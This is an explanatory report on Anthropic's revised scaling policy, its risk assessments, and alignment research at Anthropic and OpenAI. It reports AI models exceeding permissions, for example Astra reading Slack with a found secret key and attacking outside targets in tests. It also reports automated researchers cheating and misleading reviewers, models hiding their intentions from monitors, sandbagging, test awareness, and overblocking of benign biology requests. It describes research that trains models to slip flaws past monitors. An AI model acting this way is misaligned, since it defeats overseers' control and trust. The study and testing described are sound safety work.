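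The remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

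Anthropic revised the text four times in the following five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
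| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that uncertain test results had weakened Anthropic's case for action by others, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards the company had expected to need might be impossible for it to achieve alone. It cites a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

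As GovAI explains, the old rule also gave the company's staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop the company's work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, set out the company's reasoning in a separate post.

GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A footnote in the second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge to pause as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. GovAI thinks an honest statement of the company's limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

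GovAI still expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led governments to act, while a report that admits high risk and defends deployment would cause much less alarm. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. It argues that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

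Anthropic's argument from competition seems sound for the most burdensome safeguards, but it does not explain why the company made so few promises that would be easy to keep. GovAI suggests setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap, or requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. Either would give responsible scaling staff a definite requirement to enforce without putting Anthropic far behind a competitor.

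### Who drafts, challenges and signs

Anthropic's experts on each threat assess the risk and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence in the draft, and the company usually also consults trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback and decide whether to approve it. They must then share the report, the internal criticism and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

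If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, arguing that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must both approve the report. In that case, staff must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A similar chain exists for individual models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), drawing on that model's system card. The Takeoff Intel team evaluated particular capabilities, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised its work, and the findings went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. After that, Mowshowitz wrote, the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". This summary is unfair, because the written procedure gives the officer a share in the decision, but the procedure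 does not oblige either of them to accept the critics' view.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a severe misalignment has gone unnoticed. Staff writing the report must decide whether "unlikely" or "very unlikely" fits the evidence, and defend the choice to colleagues who have seen the same data.

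Anthropic also had Claude review that assessment. This is probably worth doing, since a model can quickly find inconsistencies in a long document. But the review can't count as an independent check, because the assessment is about whether Claude might deceive people. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models do much of the research behind risk assessments, staff should consider whether those models have tampered with the evidence.

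Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and contains redactions that would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions or its reasons for the redactions.

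Anthropic has gone further than these rules require. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received a non-public supplement with Anthropic's internal review and some results from the company's monitoring for faster AI research. Outsiders could not otherwise check that part of Anthropic's case, because the pace of its research is mostly visible only within the company.

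### The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports findings on automated AI research and on two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 is the threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, like earlier models, as having reached it, so the ASL-3 protections had to apply. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity currently prevents a well-funded team from developing one. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but that without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

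A model can therefore know a great deal of biology and still fall short of CB-2, because the team still needs the specialist if the model is unreliable at one essential stage. Anthropic's staff compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model, and found only modest differences in their tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that they had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, so they judged that it had not reached CB-2 either.

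This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the earlier one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before, staff reached their CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". The comparison with Opus 5.5 could not remove that uncertainty. Anthropic had used the same approach in July for Claude Opus 5, which it compared with the first Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the weaknesses Anthropic identified then included the model's unproductive checking of its own work and its tendency to overcomplicate tasks. Further training might fix such faults fairly quickly, so they need to be reassessed for each new model.

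The safeguards were more cautious than the finding. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These seem much like what it plans for a model that does reach CB-2, which is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. If staff were wrong about CB-2, these protections would limit the damage.

Such precautions hinder legitimate users. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been catching too many harmless ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company still barred work that could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. Responsible scaling staff have to document and assess changes like this. Anthropic has promised to report noteworthy departures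 from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, and to try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

On automated AI research, staff concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, although its abilities matched or slightly exceeded those of Mythos 5.1.

They also had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the test with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an increase of nine times nine, or 81-fold. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

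Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If Anthropic had hired many more researchers or bought far more chips in the same period, staff would have to estimate how much those contributed. Staff reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Outside testing was consistent with this, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release.

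The July revision of the policy makes this threshold harder to cross in one important case. If AI progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools but continues at its old pace with them, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on this test, even though the models might account for most of the progress. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is a reason to expect more of the same. The test fits that purpose, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research before meeting it.

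Anthropic's judgements about automated research now depend less on formal tests. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that confidently ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached its earlier research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Mowshowitz criticised the company for relying on a survey of its own employees, though he agreed that the model could be released. In July he complained that the tests of autonomy were still saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Measuring actual research speed avoids that problem, but only people with access to the company's internal data can check the result.

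The biological and research findings in September had barely changed from those in the July card for Claude Opus 5. The main difference was in alignment, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5's cyber abilities separately because the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. Version 2.2 of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under continuing assessment, but the rewrite removed that listing. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical because of its cyber abilities, but those abilities alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Other teams at Anthropic can demand cyber safeguards, as they did for Opus 5.5, but responsible scaling staff have no comparable rule they can use to require them.

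### What the change did to staff leverage

Under the old policy, someone who needed engineers for a safeguard could point out that the next model might have to wait for it. Anthropic credits this pressure with the development of the biological classifiers it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. The pressure helped get work done long before anyone had to consider a pause.

Staff still have that leverage when defending protections Anthropic already has, but they have lost much of it when seeking expensive future safeguards. A proposal to launch a CB-1 model without strong classifiers would contradict the company's own plan, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse to approve it. A security team that wants protection against state attackers can cite the Roadmap and the industry recommendations, but can no longer argue that the policy forbids Anthropic from continuing without it.

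In return, staff have more ways to make a problem known. At least 200 employees read the unredacted Risk Report, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading one. The July revision reduced this advantage somewhat by restricting the full text to a smaller group. In the report, the company must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Staff can also write more frankly, because a bad finding is less likely to stop the company's work.

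Publicity is probably a weaker tool than a rule in the situation that matters most, when a model is dangerous, the safeguard is expensive and a competitor is about to release something similar. The old rule might have failed there too, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax it, but those who wanted to proceed would have had to invoke that exception publicly. Now those who want to wait have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for proceeding rests largely on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must also agree to it.

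The higher estimate of alignment risk is a small early example. Staff were able to record a worse assessment in August, which Anthropic published before releasing Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. A "low" risk might well have been acceptable under the old policy, so the releases don't prove that staff lost an argument they would have won under it. A better test will come when Anthropic rates the risk as high in a Risk Report.

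## Alignment research at Anthropic

The alignment ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports and system cards depend on evidence from researchers who study how Claude behaves and why. The Alignment Science team mostly runs experiments on what models do, while the Interpretability team studies the computation inside them.

Anthropic advertises for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* who wants to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". Much of the work concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model whose work is too difficult for people to check. One proposed solution is AI Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Other staff work on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad, and some stress-test the company's safety methods by attacking them.

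Anthropic lists training models to subvert a safety technique as a typical project. Suppose a researcher has built a monitor that catches a model when it hides flaws in code. The researcher trains a copy of the model to get flaws past the monitor, then gives the original and the copy the same few hundred programming tasks. If the monitor misses far more of the copy's flaws, the researcher reads the missed cases, improves the monitor and trains the copy again. The researcher probably spends most of the time writing software that runs the tasks and checks the results, which explains why Anthropic asks for strong engineering as well as research experience.

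A project like this can lead to a paper and also help Anthropic decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In its August 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic cites its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to doubt that its models have severe hidden misalignment. The job includes writing papers, blog posts and talks, and running experiments for the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic doesn't specify how staff divide their time between publishing and policy work. The main practical difference between the two is the deadline, since a researcher can delay a paper to run another experiment but has to finish an assessment before the launch.

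The second group tries to work out how trained models produce their answers. Anthropic's advert *Research Scientist, Interpretability* calls this understanding "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". Staff can read every weight in Claude, but the weights are unlabelled numbers. According to Anthropic, the researchers develop methods for recovering the algorithms a model has learned, and test them in toy scenarios and at scale in large models. A toy model is useful because the researcher can know in advance what the method should find. An older advert from 2024, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, also includes building software to run experiments and display their results.

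### The alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Before releasing Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic staff put it through an automated behavioural audit, which the company describes as its most comprehensive alignment test. The audit covered about 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

In Petri, an open-source tool for the same kind of testing, one model acts as the auditor. It invents a situation that might lead the target model to misbehave, then talks to the target over several turns. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores the worst behaviour in it, for example from 1 to 10. This lets staff test far more situations than they could write and read themselves, but they have to trust the judge's scores or check a sample by hand.

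Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get past its set limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The remaining attempts were all minor, and the model reported them itself. It was also much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse.

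Staff broadened the testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good test of honesty because a model that cannot succeed must admit failure, cheat or pretend to have finished. Anthropic acknowledges that this testing still has limits.

The model did less well in a separate set of tests, in which staff ran it as an agent in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards that catch some malicious requests in the public product. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, although it also helped most readily with benign security tasks and tasks that could serve attack or defence. A model can therefore respect its operator's limits very well and still be too willing to help an operator who wants to do harm.

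Outside testing did little to confirm the alignment findings. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks, all to learn how much the model might speed up AI research. METR states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

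### Why the risk rating rose to "low"

Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any Claude model, but its misalignment risk was rated "low", which is higher than the "very low" rating for Opus 5. The rating changed between the two releases for reasons unrelated to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic based the July rating on its earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and on finding no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In the full wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, the risk was very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Incidents in cyber evaluations then made the company less certain. On 1 September, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk at "low rather than very low". Three weeks later it kept that rating for Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the argument.

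That argument's most demanding claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, the particular way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. In its view, each of these alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

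Several weak pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. If two tests each miss a fault one time in five and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in both the audit and the adversarial experiments. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and warns that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would weaken the evidence from earlier models.

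The better scores therefore strengthened one of the four grounds but left the doubts about the others. Keeping the rating at "low" seems right. The new scenarios have the same weakness as OpenAI's honeypot test of Astra, because both are modelled on known incidents. In November Anthropic still rated its next flagship model, Mythos 5.2, "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

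### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether Claude could train out the kinds of faults that audits find in models. They chose ten well-known failures and, for each one, a small public model with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model to improve |
|---|---|---|
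| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
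| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

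For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each described its proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its account afterwards. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five could see it.

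The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score), it is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect result. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the matching root. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall. An automated researcher therefore could not win by doing very well on one test and neglecting the others.

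The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits, the improved models did better in almost every comparison. The gains varied widely. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, but when Chen and colleagues reran the full system on sycophancy, it closed 23% to 29%.

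These methods may have preserved the models' general abilities less well than claimed. The check rejected a method only if the damage was statistically clear, and with a few hundred questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but such a consistent pattern looks more like a real decline than chance.

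### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method. The experimenters then implemented each idea, trained the model three times from different random starting points, and scored it the same way as the automated researchers' methods.

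The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The human researchers closed 20% of the gap on deception. The human ideas were very weak competition on three of the failures, where none both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the automated researchers could see how an idea scored and try again, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The automated researchers' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Staff at frontier developers might have done better than the 28 human researchers, since they have more time and resources.

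These are serious objections, and a fair contest would let people run experiments too. But the conditions also reflect an advantage of automation. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the 28 received, so a company can afford to let it try many ideas that fail.

In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new automated runs from a human idea and let the system choose the direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, so an experienced researcher's choice of direction apparently didn't add anything. Human ideas may still have helped, because in both groups the system had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people.

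### The parts of the job that models may take over

Judging by these results, the work most at risk is finding a better training method for a fault that a benchmark already measures. That work includes reading earlier papers, writing the code, running the experiment and adjusting the method. Anthropic has some evidence that the approach could extend to its own products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full process. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. However, the search chose that method using Petri scores, so 65% probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

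The automated researchers' results give some reason to doubt that originality will protect many people's jobs. The automated researchers tended to follow the best-known papers, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when another model rejected proposals that were too familiar, the novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. This is weak evidence about good ideas, because a model assigned the scores and the more novel method for sycophancy did worse in the Petri audit.

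The experiment depended on people mainly to choose what to measure. Before accepting a benchmark, they inspected roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also found that training against a single benchmark did not improve results on other tests. In an earlier study of automated alignment research, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. People still have to notice a new kind of failure before there can be a score to improve.

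People also have to check what the automated researchers did. Of their 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 cases the automated researcher reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (a few cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 is among the methods the paper reports. But Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating, so 39 is better read as a minimum.

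Checking automated alignment research may be harder than it sounds. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of experiments at another organisation, Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when.

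The danger is greatest in research where people can't use a benchmark to settle who is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors in such research could go unnoticed and add up to an overconfident safety assessment. Training a model to satisfy reviewers tends to leave the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different people. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to this kind of research.

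Alignment research at Anthropic includes much of the work behind the Risk Report. A model can find a training method that lowers a deception score, and a person can verify the score. But deciding whether unnoticed misalignment is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" has no known correct answer to check against, so Anthropic would have much less reason to trust a model with that decision, even if the model wrote a persuasive argument. In the near term, alignment researchers will probably spend less time inventing fixes and more time looking for new failures, designing tests and judging evidence.

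### The global workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, presented a way to see part of what a model is working on while it produces an answer. Behavioural tests cannot show this directly.

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing automatically, and only a small part of its information becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses. They looked for a similar division in language models.

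Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't yet. In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The inputs here are a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing a text. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the effect of each activation on what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern of activity tends to make the model more likely to mention France later, across thousands of texts, the lens labels that pattern "France". A researcher can then look for the pattern in a new text where the word never appears.

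The researchers call the collection of such patterns the J-space, and they tested it for five properties that the theory predicts. The model can report what is in the J-space, can bring a concept into it and hold it there on request, and uses it for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out. Many processes can also draw on the same contents. For example, Anthropic found that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

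The fifth property is that most processing happens without the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but, in Anthropic's words, "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the J-space contributes to reasoning, because blocking a pattern that only accompanied reasoning should have made little difference.

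For alignment, the J-space would be most useful if it could reveal plans that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. If a plan requires several deliberate steps, some of them may appear in the J-space. A bad habit that is as automatic as grammar might not appear there, so finding nothing suspicious in the J-space would not prove that a model is safe.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts whom the company invited. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory that inspired the work, which made them well qualified to judge it but not entirely disinterested. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that the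 report changed partly in response to their questions. The question in their title goes beyond the experiments, which concern what the J-space does and cannot by themselves establish whether Claude experiences anything.

### What outsiders could have done

Most of the experiment with automated researchers could have taken place outside Anthropic. Anyone can download the weights of the five target models, and the main tests used public benchmarks, though an outside group would have had to pay for Claude and computing time. The exception is the trial on the early version of Opus 4.8, because Anthropic doesn't release unfinished models to the public. Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley, Chen worked through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Arcadia Impact has run its own automated alignment research.

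An outside group could also run a behavioural audit of Opus 5.5 now that the model is on sale. To do so before the release, the group would have needed early access, as METR had for its tests of AI research. Even then, it could not have reproduced the whole argument for the "low" rating, which also depends on how Anthropic trained its models and how it monitors their use inside the company.

The workspace research needed the deepest access. Customers exchange text with Claude, but researchers must read its activations to use the Jacobian lens and change them to run the blocking experiment. Academics could use the same methods to find out whether a model with public weights has a J-space too, but they would need Anthropic's help to establish that about Claude. Dehaene and Naccache influenced the research with good questions, but they presumably had to rely on Anthropic's staff to run any new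 experiment on Claude.

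## Alignment research at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person and run many copies of it. Anthropic later experimented with automated researchers on a much narrower range of problems.

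In the team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, a weak model stood in for human supervisors. Researchers trained GPT-4 on the often wrong answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model but below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. The result was encouraging, though the experiment did not involve a model that was trying to deceive its supervisor.

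OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. The pledge didn't cover computing power bought later, so if OpenAI's total had grown fourfold, the pledge would have come to 5% of it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

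Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever was the team's most senior advocate, but he had probably lost much of his influence well before he left, because he had voted the previous November to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, a decision reversed within days.

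OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission among staff and the public, ended in February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Neither team mainly did technical alignment research, so their closures matter less to this section than the end of Superalignment.

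### Preparing for AI that helps to build AI

The OpenAI job closest to Superalignment's old task is now *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build their successors, which then help build the next generation. The job covers any measure against losing control of such systems. OpenAI places it in Preparedness, a team that the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI had disbanded.

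A researcher may have to turn an instruction as vague as "prepare for future misalignment threats" into a project. For example, the researcher could study sandbagging by training a model to do deliberately poor work on safety research, then testing whether the company's audits detect this. A model trained to misbehave for this purpose is called a model organism. It lets staff study a fault that has not yet appeared in any product.

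Other work is closer to current operations. Staff build automated audits that search large amounts of real usage for the worst behaviour. They track how much of the technical staff's work models can do, which helps OpenAI decide how much to invest in alignment and security. They also look for dangers that the company's safety cases have missed, and prototype ways to verify that developers comply with future safety agreements.

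It is hard to tell whether someone is doing this job well, because a researcher may not find out for years that they prepared for the wrong danger, and may see nothing happen even if they prepared for the right one. OpenAI acknowledges these "weak feedback loops" in its advert and asks for good judgement about which research to do first. It also wants people who can build prototypes quickly, improve them until they become a regular part of the company's safety checks, and persuade colleagues to adopt them. Anthropic's equivalent advert puts more emphasis on papers and talks.

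Some of OpenAI's published alignment research covers models that run for a long time without supervision. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. When staff trained a model to remember them better, it also stayed aligned for longer. Some misbehaviour may therefore come from forgetting a limit, which is easier to fix than deliberate disobedience. Staff also built a monitor that examines the whole session instead of single actions, and can pause the model and alert the user.

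In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The tests covered jailbreaks, false claims and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share.

### How staff tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how staff simulated the model's use inside the company before releasing it in September 2026. They took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to earlier models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They kept each conversation up to its last turn, then had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

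Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

To check whether the simulation was realistic, staff showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. The method has an advantage over invented scenarios because its tasks come from real work.

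Astra also did better than Sol on tests that staff designed to provoke bad behaviour. After a warning such as a denied access request, Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. When staff disabled a search tool that the task needed, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because testing lasted only three days and because Astra, at the highest reasoning setting, wrote in about half of all samples that it might be in a test.

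The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hard cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. In OpenAI's honeypot test for the same general kind of failure, Astra never attacked a forbidden target. The difference between the two tests suggests that what Astra had learned did not carry over fully to a new situation. But Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected its behaviour.

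### Monitorability as a research problem

A researcher who wants to know whether Astra would attack a real target has to find out why it held back or went ahead in a test. The model's written reasoning is often the best evidence. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason in writing because they did better at mathematics and coding. Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the benefit for oversight was a "happy coincidence", in an article the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

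A model's actions alone are often enough to reveal a destructive act, such as deleting a database. They are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because deliberately poor research looks like an honest mistake. This matters particularly for staff who prepare for self-improving AI. If a model does much of the company's safety research, they need to know whether an experiment failed because the model sandbagged.

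Training can destroy this evidence. Suppose a grader reads a model's reasoning and lowers the score whenever the model mentions cheating. The model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a coding model trained this way learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Researchers therefore try not to grade the reasoning directly, even though this leaves unpleasant content in it.

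A new design could have a similar effect without any such pressure. Current models can do only a limited amount of computation before they write the next token, so they have to write out intermediate steps on long problems. A model that could do more of this work internally would have less need to write those steps down. It might also be faster or more capable, which gives companies a reason to build it.

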